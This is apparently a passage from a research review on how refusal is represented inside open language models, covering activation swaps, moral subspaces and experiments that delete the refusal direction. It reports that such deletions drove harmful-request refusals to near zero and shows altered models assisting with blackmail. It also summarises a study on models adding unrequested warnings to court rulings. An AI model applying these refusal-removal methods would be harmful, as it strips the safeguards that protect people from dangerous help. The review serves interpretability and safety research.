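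The preprint uses a moral subspace, a small set of directions that carry moral content in a model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson found it by comparing morally loaded texts with neutral ones. In one illustrative pair, the first text has a driver stop to help a fallen cyclist, and the second has him slow down and wait for the lights to change. The directions along which such pairs differ most make up the subspace.

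The main test then uses matched requests. One asks for help embezzling money from an employer, for example, and its partner asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both requests and save the activations.
2. Replace the activations from one request with those from the other, and measure how far the model moves along its refusal direction.
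3. Repeat the replacement, but only along the first k directions of the moral subspace, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Divide the second movement by the first.

The result is the transfer,

R(k) = (movement after replacing k moral directions) / (movement after replacing everything).

An R(k) of 1 means those k directions account for the whole effect, and 0 means they account for none of it. The same calculation works for moral judgement, using the direction that separates activations before an approving verdict from those before a disapproving one.

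The first experiment on OLMo-3 used 23 pairs of requests. Replacing the whole representation moved the refusal measure by 0.083, while replacing only a three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by 0.028, a transfer of about 0.34. Replacing three random directions had almost no effect. For judgement, the full replacement moved the measure by 0.046 and the subspace replacement moved it by 0.024, a transfer of about 0.52.

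Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 pairs and widened the subspace one stage at a time:

| Moral directions replaced | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Judgement transfer keeps rising as the swap includes more moral content, while refusal transfer levels off after three directions. A single harm direction gives a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as high as all 16 moral directions together. The preprint concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a cue for harm and depends little on the model's wider moral knowledge. If so, the model could represent a broken promise as wrong without this affecting whether it refuses.

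The evidence for a gap between the two curves is suggestive at best. The preprint gives no interval for the gap at each number of directions, only for the overall difference in transfer between judgement and refusal, which is 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39). This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. The preprint estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs, and it used 42. The plateau appeared again in the 19 new pairs, but only the refusal curve was new, because every run used the same pairs for judgement.

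The harm cue also explains less than the paper's headline suggests. Swapping only the harm direction gives a transfer of 0.33, which leaves two thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained. About 76% of the effect on refusal comes from outside the 16 moral directions, and much of that is still unidentified. Harm may therefore not be the largest part of what refusal depends on, although it is the best identified.

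OLMo-3 is a strange choice for the main causal result because it doesn't refuse very reliably. On a scale of requests with increasingly bad intent, from making a monthly budget to laundering money, it refused only about 17% of the worst ones. The swap test measures movement inside the model, so it can work without many refusals, but it gives less evidence about how the model would behave.

Two further comparisons within OLMo-3 support different conclusions. One is the cosine between the refusal and judgement directions just before the reply, which is 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as active separation, which seems too strong because chance alone often produces a cosine this small at that position. The result shows only that the two directions have no detectable overlap.

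The other comparison suggests that the two are not wholly independent. Erasing the judgement direction at one layer increased OLMo-3's refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while erasing random directions left the total at 62. Moral judgement may affect refusal, or the erased direction may happen to lie near something else involved in refusing. The preprint does not establish which explanation is correct.

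### Differences between models

If refusal depended only on harm in every model, the account would be simple. Llama 3.1 spoils it:

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer from one harm direction | Does refusal still respond halfway through the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Yes, when the swap removes harmful content |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Only when the swap adds harmful content |
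| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 | Yes, in both cases |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No swap test | No swap test | No swap test | Reasoning written before the answer can reverse it |

In Llama 3.1, the moral subspace accounts for most of the effect on both refusal and judgement, while harm alone accounts for less. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether several harm directions together could explain the rest, but four harm directions overlapped with the relevant moral directions no more than four directions built from positive and negative sentiment did. Refusal in this model apparently depends on broad moral content, which makes it more likely that removing refusal would also damage moral judgement.

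Qwen2.5 falls in between. Its refusal depends on more than the single harm direction, but the gap between refusal and judgement is 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 that includes zero. The result counts as indeterminate under the rules fixed before the experiment.

These comparisons depend heavily on the layer. Llama's figures come from layer 12, because by layer 16 its refusal no longer responded consistently when the swap removed harmful content. OLMo-3's main figures come from layer 16. At layer 12, its refusal transfer is 0.43 and its judgement transfer is 0.53. That 0.10 gap is smaller than the gap that left Qwen2.5 unresolved, though the preprint still classes OLMo-3 as relying on harm. The difference between the two models is more robust than the difference between OLMo-3's two scores, since Llama's refusal transfer at layer 12 is still about twice OLMo-3's.

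It's hard to say why the models differ, because there are only four and they vary in developer, size, training and vocabulary.

GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The evidence about what its refusal depends on is purely correlational, and the numbers change dramatically with the position:

- At the end of the request, the cosine between the refusal and harm directions is 0.977, which would make them almost the same direction.
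- During the written reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm.
- The cosine between the harm direction at the request and the refusal direction later on is only 0.16.

The first figure is weak evidence against the claim that harm and refusal are separate, because both directions at that position come from overlapping comparisons of harmful and harmless requests and so would almost have to coincide. The preprint itself says that finding harm in the refusal direction there is close to tautological. The 0.16 is more informative because it compares harm at one stage with refusal at another, but the directions may differ simply because the model is doing different things at the two positions.

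Behavioural evidence suggests that GPT-OSS can still change whether it refuses after it has read a request. When Reblitz-Richardson placed an argument for refusing in the model's reasoning, it refused all seven harmless requests. An argument for answering led it to comply with six of ten harmful requests, and five of ten when repeated. The samples are small, and the experiment does not identify which internal signal changes the decision.

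### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. These refusals are a useful comparison, because whatever they share with safety refusals is unlikely to be a representation of harm.

For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question asked for something the model couldn't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asked for something sensitive about a real target. The other two were versions of these that a model should answer. The researchers tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, along with copies of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

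For each kind of refusal, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations for the answerable questions from those for the refused ones. The directions for knowledge and safety refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. By the rule for deleting directions, removing one would leave about 61 to 72% of the other's length, so the two overlap heavily but are not the same.

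Probes transferred less evenly between the two kinds of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their answerable partners 80 to 86% of the time. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. If the safety probe had learned mainly to detect harm, it should have done badly on questions about things that don't exist. Its success suggests that it had learned something closer to refusal in general.

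This isn't quite conclusive, because the subjects overlap too. A model might treat a request for an invented person's phone number as an invasion of privacy if it doesn't detect that the person is invented. The knowledge questions could then be weakly associated with harm, and part of the shared direction might reflect that association.

According to Son and colleagues, a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. In the last layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about legality and privacy from words about what information is available. Steering with the separate parts also changed the stated reason for refusing. These results do not show that the model decides to refuse before it registers any harm. The researchers measured only the final token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues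 had already found that refusal dominates, and the harm signal appears earlier, at the end of the request.

Language models seem to recognise some questions as unanswerable but answer them anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models mathematical and programming questions that break a formal rule. One asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined because computing it requires dividing by zero. The models often answered such questions, in one case with 0. Yet a single direction in their activations could be used to tell impossible questions from answerable ones before the reply began. Given a random pair with one question of each kind, this method picked out the impossible one about 94% of the time.

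This recognition direction had an average cosine similarity of just 0.087 with the safety refusal direction. Adding the recognition direction to the activations changed how often models pointed out that something was wrong with the question. In the clearest cases, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than that of random directions, although a language model helped label the replies and no human checked all of them.

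Du and Hu's 0.087 is far below Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79, but the two studies compared different things. Son and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal, using only questions the models refused. Du and Hu compared recognition with refusal, and their models almost never used ordinary refusal language for impossible questions. Both results could hold if models recognise different problems along different directions but use a common mechanism whenever they decline.

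Du and Hu first removed the directions along which answerable questions vary most, so that shared subject matter and format wouldn't hide the recognition signal. Without this step, the average cosine with safety refusal rises to 0.240, and one case reaches 0.781. They attribute most of the increase to topic and wording, which may be right. Anyone studying harm and refusal must also choose what to subtract first, and an angle close to 90 degrees can be partly due to that choice.

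## What remains when refusal is removed

Researchers can use the angle between two directions to predict how deleting one will affect the other, but to test the prediction they have to delete the refusal direction and question the model before and after. Reblitz-Richardson did this with OLMo-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in an appendix to the preprint on what refusal depends on. If a model judges harm partly through its tendency to refuse, its judgement should get worse without it.

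### Before and after

Reblitz-Richardson changed each model's weights so that one layer could no longer write along the refusal direction, and took four measurements before and after the change:

- the share of harmful requests the model refused
- the accuracy of newly trained probes that read moral themes, such as care or fairness, from its activations
- the number of dimensions this moral content occupied
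- the share of 48 forced-choice moral questions the model answered correctly

A forced-choice question presents a scenario and makes the model pick a verdict from fixed options. In all three models, the probes scored 100% and the moral content occupied five dimensions, both before and after. The refusals and the verdicts changed:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on moral questions | Correct answers out of 48 |
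|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% | 36 → 29 |

The cleanest comparison is Qwen2.5, which went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none and still got 39 questions right. Such a model would presumably help someone poison a well while still picking the verdict that doing so is wrong.

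OLMo-3 refused less often to begin with, turning down just over half of the harmful requests and only a quarter of another set that included borderline ones. Refusals fell to zero on that set too, and accuracy on the moral questions differed by only two percentage points.

After the deletion, Llama 3.1 still refused nearly half of the harmful requests, yet it answered seven fewer moral questions correctly. This result shows that partly removing refusal can lower a model's score on moral questions, but it leaves open how Llama would judge harm with no refusal at all. In a separate test with borderline requests, the deletion raised compliance from 70% to 95% in Llama, from 75% to 100% in OLMo-3, and from 90% to 100% in Qwen2.5.

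### What 48 questions can show

Each question is worth about two percentage points, so the scores look more precise than they are. When a model answers the same questions twice, the useful evidence lies in the answers that changed. Suppose the deletion unsettled the model without harming its judgement. A changed answer would then be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss, and the chance that n changes all go the same way would be

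2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

where the 2 covers both possibilities, all gains or all losses. For OLMo-3's two extra correct answers, this comes to 1 in 2. For Qwen2.5's three lost answers it is 1 in 4, and for Llama's seven it is 1 in 64.

This calculation overstates the evidence if other answers also changed and cancelled out. The preprint doesn't list individual answers, but its 95% interval for Llama's loss is 6 to 25 percentage points, which is about what seven changes in one direction would produce. So Llama's loss on these questions probably isn't due to chance, while the other two results are compatible with no effect.

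These results are also compatible with a fair amount of damage. If the deletion would spoil one in ten of Qwen2.5's answers on a much longer test, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of losing only three or fewer answers in a sample of 48 questions. It is reasonable to guess that Qwen2.5 kept its moral judgement, but the test can't confirm it.

The comparison between models has the same weakness, because Llama's loss differs from Qwen2.5's by only four questions, too few to establish that the models differ. The nine-question gap between Llama and OLMo-3 is better evidence that the loss varies from model to model.

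No model started near 100%, so the questions were at least hard enough for a loss to show. If each question had two options, guessing would get about 24 right, and Llama's lead over guessing would have shrunk from 12 questions to five.

### Why Llama's judgement suffered

Deleting any direction disturbs a model, so Llama's loss of accuracy might have had nothing to do with refusal. To check, Reblitz-Richardson deleted random directions, matching the size of the disturbance to that from deleting the refusal direction. Accuracy averaged 74.7% and varied by only about 0.7 points between random directions, well under what one of the original 36 questions was worth. When the random deletions were twice as large, accuracy was still 74%.

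Random directions are a weak control because deleting one usually has little effect on anything the model uses. A direction the model uses for something else is a better control. Reblitz-Richardson deleted the persona direction, which separates text in an assistant's voice from neutral text, and accuracy stayed at 75%. Llama's drop in accuracy therefore seems specific to the refusal direction, or to something that lies along it.

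The preprint also reports what happened at half strength:

| Strength of the deletion in Llama 3.1 | Harmful requests refused | Moral questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
| Half | 90% | 4 |
| Full | 47.5% | 7 |

Stronger deletions damaged the model's judgement more, as one would expect if the deletion caused the loss. Judgement also got worse before refusal changed, so the loss can't be a side effect of the model becoming more compliant.

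The half-strength result deserves some caution. The preprint gives an interval of 2 to 17 percentage points, which excludes zero, but if each change were a coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Judgement may also have changed before refusal because many of the harmful requests are so blatant that the model still refuses them after a half-strength deletion, while a small change could alter its answer to a moral question it is unsure about. Refusal could therefore depend on the direction as much as judgement does and still change only after more of the direction is deleted.

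Reblitz-Richardson's explanation draws on the swapping experiments, which suggested that Llama's refusal depends on broad moral content while OLMo-3's depends mostly on harm. A direction estimated from Llama's refusals would then include moral content, so deleting it would remove some of what the model uses to judge.

Timing is the other part of the explanation. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced harmful content with harmless content at layers 8, 12 and 14, Llama consistently moved away from refusing. At layer 16 the replacement had no consistent effect, apparently because refusal was already determined by then. On this account, refusal and judgement in Llama use the same moral content early on, so interfering with one also interferes with the other.

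Just before the reply, the cosine between the refusal and judgement directions is 0.08 in Llama, 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. By the rule for deleting directions, removing refusal should leave 99.7% of the judgement direction's length in Llama and about 95% in Qwen2.5, so Llama should have been affected least. The early-stage account is a plausible explanation of why it wasn't, because the shared content would be in earlier layers than the ones where these cosines were measured. But the account was fitted to three models after the results were known, and the preprint describes the link between what refusal depends on and how cleanly it can be removed as correlational across models.

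It is also unclear whether Llama lost moral judgement specifically. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 open models, points out that a component that changes a moral answer might respond to moral content, to judgements of conduct in general, or to a cue word such as "wrong". It therefore compares moral cases with cases of etiquette or prudence, such as a rude remark or a risky shortcut. On average, annotators rated the moral pairs 2.8 out of 3 for moral content and the comparison pairs 0.2.

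Reblitz-Richardson's before-and-after test doesn't check whether the altered Llama also got worse at judging rude remarks. If so, the deletion would have damaged more than its ability to judge right and wrong.

### Whether the internal signals survive

The probes' perfect scores are weak evidence that removing refusal left the models' moral representations unchanged, because the probes' task was easy. In OLMo-3, moral probes scored 100% at all 25 training stages that Reblitz-Richardson examined, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish even a partly trained model from a finished one.

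In Llama, for example, the probes stayed at 100% while the model lost seven questions. The model may have used intact moral information less well, or the deletion may have damaged the information in a way the probes couldn't detect. New probes are especially likely to miss such damage because they can find information wherever it now lies in the activations, including places that the model's later layers don't use.

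The probes also detect moral themes in short texts, which is a different task from telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues measured the harm signal in requests directly, but they used a different method to make their models comply. They fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the harm score at the end of those requests hardly changed, even as the number of training examples grew.

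This is good evidence that a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. It is weaker evidence about models without refusal, because the refusal signal also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's activations just before its reply for harmless requests and for the harmful requests it now accepted. The difference was still a refusal direction. Adding it to harmless requests often made the model refuse them, and this effect weakened only slightly with more training examples.

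The fine-tuning seems to have left both signals largely in place and changed how the model responded to them. Such a light change is unlikely to have destroyed the harm signal while leaving the refusal signal intact. A stricter test would be to delete the refusal direction and then measure the harm score.

The score also measures only recognition. A model can still group a request with harmful ones while getting worse at saying whether and why it is harmful. These results, like those of Reblitz-Richardson's test, come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

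### When deleting the direction does not remove refusal

There is more than one way to delete the refusal direction, and two of them had opposite effects on OLMo-3. Changing the weights to remove it reduced refusals to zero. Reblitz-Richardson also removed the direction from one layer's output while the model was running, without changing the weights. With this intervention, the model refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It refused 33 requests it had previously complied with and complied with 17 it had previously refused.

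The changed replies were all coherent, so the model had not broken down. Deleting each of five random directions in the same way changed no decisions. The direction clearly affects whether OLMo-3 refuses, but this form of deletion changed which requests the model refused instead of stopping it from refusing.

The reshuffling changed half of the model's decisions about harmful requests, while its score on 120 moral questions went from 89 to 90. Compared with the random deletions, the difference in accuracy was under one percentage point, with an interval from about −2 to 3. The preprint more cautiously reports no effect on judgement at a detection level of about 13 points. The stable score is the best evidence that OLMo-3's verdicts don't simply follow its refusals, but it can't show how the model judges without refusal, since the model was refusing more than before.

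Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction in GPT-OSS, the reasoning model, that removed refusal while leaving the model coherent. A direction taken from the end of the prompt changed 4% of refusals, and one taken from the end of the written reasoning changed none. A direction averaged over all of the written reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by turning the output into nonsense. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in this model doesn't pass through a single bottleneck.

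Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi had more success with the same model, GPT-OSS, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026). They tested four open reasoning models on 487 prompts. Using a direction averaged over the written reasoning, they reduced the share of GPT-OSS answers that counted as refusals from 93.4% to 3.5%.

The researchers also examined 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. After the deletion, GPT-OSS failed to finish 4.1% of its outputs on these prompts, up from 2.4%, and its answers averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (no compliance) to 1 (full compliance). Deleting a direction taken from the end of the prompt instead left 39.9% of outputs unfinished, and some of these looped endlessly or turned to gibberish.

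These results conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's, at least for the direction averaged over the reasoning. The two studies used different prompts and tests of whether an answer was acceptable, which may partly explain the disagreement. On the combined evidence, removing refusal from GPT-OSS with one direction is possible but unreliable. Anyone who questions the altered model about harm would first have to check that it still answers questions properly.

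### Costs to general ability

Arditi and colleagues reported that removing refusal had little effect on the other abilities of ordinary chat models. The loss is larger in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. A model that had answered 50% of the questions correctly would then answer between 35% and 47.5% correctly.

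One likely reason is that a reasoning model can settle on a refusal at any point in its written reasoning, whereas an ordinary chat model has to commit by the first words of its reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found low cosine similarity between refusal directions taken from the prompt and those taken from the reasoning, which suggests that several directions contribute to refusal. A direction averaged over thousands of words of reasoning may also capture features of reasoning itself.

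This makes it harder to interpret any loss of moral judgement. If an altered reasoning model gives a worse explanation of the dangers of a poisoned well than the original does, the deletion might have damaged its understanding of harm, or it might have made the model worse at explaining anything. A set of equally difficult non-moral questions would help distinguish these possibilities, as the etiquette questions would for Llama.

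### Changes in what models report about themselves

Removing refusal can also make a model reveal more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | With refusal | After refusal removal |
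|---|---|---|
| Reported a thought when there was one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reported a thought and named it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported a thought when there was none | 0% | 7.3% |

The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial hides an ability they have. Greater willingness to say yes can't explain the whole change, because false reports rose by only 7 points while correct ones rose by 53. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Detection also rose substantially when the researchers kept refusal in place and trained models to affirm having internal states. They used fairly weak injections for the comparison because the altered Gemma became incoherent with stronger ones.

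These results show that a model's answers before refusal is removed are an imperfect baseline, though they concern bread and other injected concepts and so don't show that refusal hides knowledge of harm. If safety training has made a model avoid discussing poisons, its original explanation of the well might be short and evasive, and the altered model could give a better one without having gained any knowledge.

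The opposite shift is possible too. In the reply inversion task, subtracting the refusal direction tended to make models answer "Certainly" even about harmless requests. If removing refusal generally makes a model more agreeable, it might approve of more acts on a moral test without losing the ability to tell good ones from bad.

The introspection experiments could distinguish ability from willingness because the researchers counted correct and false reports separately. Reblitz-Richardson gives only one accuracy figure for each model, so Llama's drop of seven correct answers could mean that it became worse at telling acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, or that it became more likely to approve of acts in general. Separate scores for the two kinds of act would show which explanation is right.

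### Explaining harm in free text

All the evidence on judgement so far comes from questions with fixed answer options, which test a model's verdicts but not its explanations. There is no known study in which researchers ask refusal-removed models to explain or debate harm in their own words and then score the answers. One may exist, but the published evidence on this question is indirect.

The nearest substitute is *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted models that would translate and summarise criminal rulings without refusing or adding warnings. They built 5,200 prompts from 100 passages in public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of which describe sexual offences. They then removed refusal from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, roughly nine times as many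 as the largest model in Reblitz-Richardson's test.

Refusals fell from 6.8% of outputs to zero, but the model still added unrequested warnings about the content, such as a remark that the passage describes a horrific act. These warnings fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%.

The surviving warnings are evidence that at least one response to harmful content can remain after refusal is removed. They are weak evidence of understanding, because a model could learn to attach a stock warning to certain words. About a third of the warnings disappeared, which suggests that warning and refusing share some causes. The passages also described harm that had already happened, and the court's clerks weren't asking for help with anything harmful. Noticing that a ruling describes an assault is easier than working out that an innocent-looking request would lead to one.

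Wuhrmann and colleagues also report that the altered model largely kept its general abilities, but scored somewhat lower on a standard test of truthfulness and became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The drop in truthfulness matters for free-text explanation because an account of the harm in poisoning the well is worse if it gets the poison's effects wrong, even if it strongly condemns the poisoning.

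A few transcripts show what altered models write when they comply. In an appendix, Yamaguchi and colleagues compare a pair of answers from each of their four models, one from before refusal was removed and one from after. Asked for help with blackmail, the original Qwen3-8B refused and wrote that blackmail is illegal, unethical and deeply harmful, and that it violates people's rights and dignity. The altered model first wrote that blackmail is illegal in many places and can lead to criminal charges, then gave the help.

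The altered model assists with the blackmail despite what at first looks like knowledge that the act is harmful. But its answer opens with a note about the legal danger to the blackmailer, and the published extract omits the original answer's point about the victim's rights and dignity. If this pattern held across many answers, it would suggest that the model kept its knowledge of the law but lost, or no longer gave unprompted, part of its explanation of the harm.

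When asked about harming neighbourhood pets, the altered GPT-OSS instead found an innocent reading of the request. It wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid giving instructions someone could misuse, then decided the request might be for a piece of fiction and answered on that basis, without plainly judging it harmful. The original model had not considered this reading, so the deletion may have changed how the model interpreted the request as well as how it responded.

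A handful of transcripts can't establish how common either pattern is, and the researchers chose these examples to show that the deletion worked. Written reasoning can also misrepresent what led a model to its answer. Still, counting compliant answers isn't enough, because the blackmail answer and the pets answer both score as compliance but suggest different things about how the model assessed the harm.

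## Where a model's knowledge of harm comes from

If a model with its refusal removed can still explain why poisoning a well is harmful, that ability may come from its earlier safety training or from pretraining. To find out which, researchers can compare it with base models and helpful-only models, which both come close to having had no safety training. They can also follow a single model through its training to see when the ability appears.

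### One model's training history

OLMo-3 suits this purpose because its developer, Ai2, released many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Reblitz-Richardson examined 25 of them, from early pretraining to reinforcement learning. At every checkpoint, probes could detect moral content in the activations, and this content occupied five dimensions.

The moral subspace also settled early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity to its position at the end of pretraining was 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised training on example answers then rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.757). Preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved it after that.

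Reblitz-Richardson compared the difference between the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests with the instruct model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity was 0.155, above the 95th percentile (0.070) of a control that accounted for the uneven spread of the activations, so the base model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that models acquire moral comprehension in pretraining and refusal almost entirely in post-training.

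To support this, it contrasts 0.999 with 0.155, which exaggerates the difference. The first figure compares the moral subspace at the end of pretraining with nearly the same thing, whereas the second compares refusal before and after post-training. The base model's refusal precursor was also very stable during pretraining. A fairer comparison looks like this:

| Comparison | Moral subspace | Refusal direction |
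|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint measured with the end of pretraining | 0.869 | 0.93 |
| End of pretraining with the model after post-training | 0.757 | 0.155 |

The first row favours refusal only because its measurements start late in pretraining. In the second row, post-training rotated the refusal direction far more than the moral subspace, by about 81 degrees compared with 41.

The choice of measurement positions may explain part of that gap. Reblitz-Richardson measured moral content in activations on the words of short stories, but measured refusal in activations on the marker just before the model's reply. That marker has no special role until post-training teaches the model to begin its answer there, so activations at that position are likely to change a lot.

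A rotation of 41 degrees isn't negligible either. The preprint describes the rotation as reorienting moral comprehension without re-teaching it. That is plausible, since probes worked equally well before and after, but their task was so easy that they could have missed a subtle change in content.

Some evidence suggests that the moral direction tracks more than memorised wording. It classified paraphrased stories about as accurately as the originals (67.7% and 66.7%), and scored 96.7% on both versions of a set of fables. But morality and harm overlap only partly, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't follow the harmfulness direction through training. OLMo-3's training history therefore shows that a model can represent moral content before safety training, but only suggests that it can represent harm that early.

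### Refusal before safety training

Some base models already refuse harmful requests, so post-training probably doesn't build refusal from scratch. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with its official instruct version and another version trained on example answers. The base model began its reply with a phrase such as "I can't" for 21% of harmful requests, while the other two did so for 98% and 99%.

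The paper then extracted a refusal direction from each version and tested what deleting or adding it did, both in that version and in others:

| Model tested | Where the direction came from | Harmful requests refused after deletion | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Example-trained | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |
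| Example-trained | Example-trained | 79% | 100% |
| Example-trained | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. This agrees with the low cosine in OLMo-3, and the paper concludes that refusal directions from base models transfer poorly. The example-trained model is an exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, even though deleting the direction changed nothing. The base model must already have contained something that could trigger refusal in the example-trained model, even if the example-trained model didn't depend on it.

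Truthfulness transferred much better. A probe trained to tell true from false statements in the base model worked about as well on the instruct model as a probe trained there. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.9% and the instruct model's scored 94.7%. Factual knowledge also carried over from the base model. This is relevant to harm because much of what makes a poisoned well harmful is factual. The study did not test whether the judgement that poisoning a well is harmful also carries over.

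Other evidence suggests continuity between base and chat models in refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from chat models and found that the corresponding base models' activations had high cosine similarity with these directions on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones. They suggest that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* also notes earlier findings that a refusal direction from an instruct model can work in the base model.

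This is compatible with the cosine of 0.155. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 units in a base model, and this difference has a cosine of 0.155 with the later refusal direction. The two groups then differ by 1.55 units along that direction. If requests within each group vary along it by only about 0.5 units, the groups are easy to tell apart there, even though most of the difference between them lies in other directions.

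This could also explain why directions transfer better from instruct model to base model than the reverse. The instruct model refuses consistently, so its activations help researchers find the part of the base model's harm signal that can produce refusal. A direction taken from the base model also includes everything else that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and most of that may have little to do with refusing. This explanation is a guess, and the studies used different models, but it fits the results better than the view that refusal is entirely new or entirely inherited.

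### Assistants in the pretraining data

A model that only continues text may refuse a request because refusal is often the most likely continuation. In a conversation where a user asks an assistant how to commit a crime, the assistant will usually decline. Pretraining data collected since the release of ChatGPT contains many conversations of this kind.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gathered 1,800 refusal documents from the data OLMo-3 was trained on before post-training. These documents have paragraphs that open with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They also found that the base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts in *XSTest* but only 5.5% of the safe ones, which use similar language. So a base model can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words, in its behaviour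 as well as its activations.

Those rates depended heavily on how the reply began. The researchers supplied the first few tokens themselves and let the base model write the rest:

| Opening supplied | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts that got a harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay," after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
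| "Sure," after a blank line | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

The two middle rows differ only in punctuation and spacing. When asked how to commit a massacre, the model with the blank line called the question serious and illegal and refused all eight times. With the space, it refused five times out of eight and began giving instructions in at least one other case.

The parameters were identical in both conditions, so whatever the model had learned about massacres was available when it started to help, though it may not have used that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models also complied without losing the harm signal, but here nobody had altered the model. The result also means that whether this base model refuses depends on the condition in which it is tested.

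Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what usually follows each opening in the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data, the more selective data used late in pretraining. These traces are worked-through answers, and the blank line seems to lead the model to write one of its own. To test this explanation on mathematics, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and retrained the model. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then raised its score from 2.4% to 37.2%.

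They ran no such retraining experiment for refusal, so the evidence there is only correlational. Replies that started with an apology had activations more like those for refusal documents. The effect of the blank line also seems specific to OLMo-3. The same opening made two Qwen3 base models refuse unsafe prompts less often.

Chatbot transcripts can't fully explain why base models refuse requests. LLaMA 1, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, also refuses some harmful requests, often in short, blunt sentences. Another possible source is text in which people refuse one another's requests, which existed long before chatbots.

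Still, these findings make recent base models a poor control group. If a safety-trained model wrote the reasoning traces in OLMo-3's data, OLMo-3 could have picked up some of that model's judgements. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that descriptions of AI behaviour in pretraining text influence how a model behaves even after post-training. A base model can judge harm without safety training of its own, but it may not have learned to do so only from ordinary human writing.

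### The "harmful request" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The evidence so far fits an account in which pretraining supplies knowledge of harm and safety training makes the model act on it by refusing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, complicates this account. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked some of the connections by changing features in the original model.

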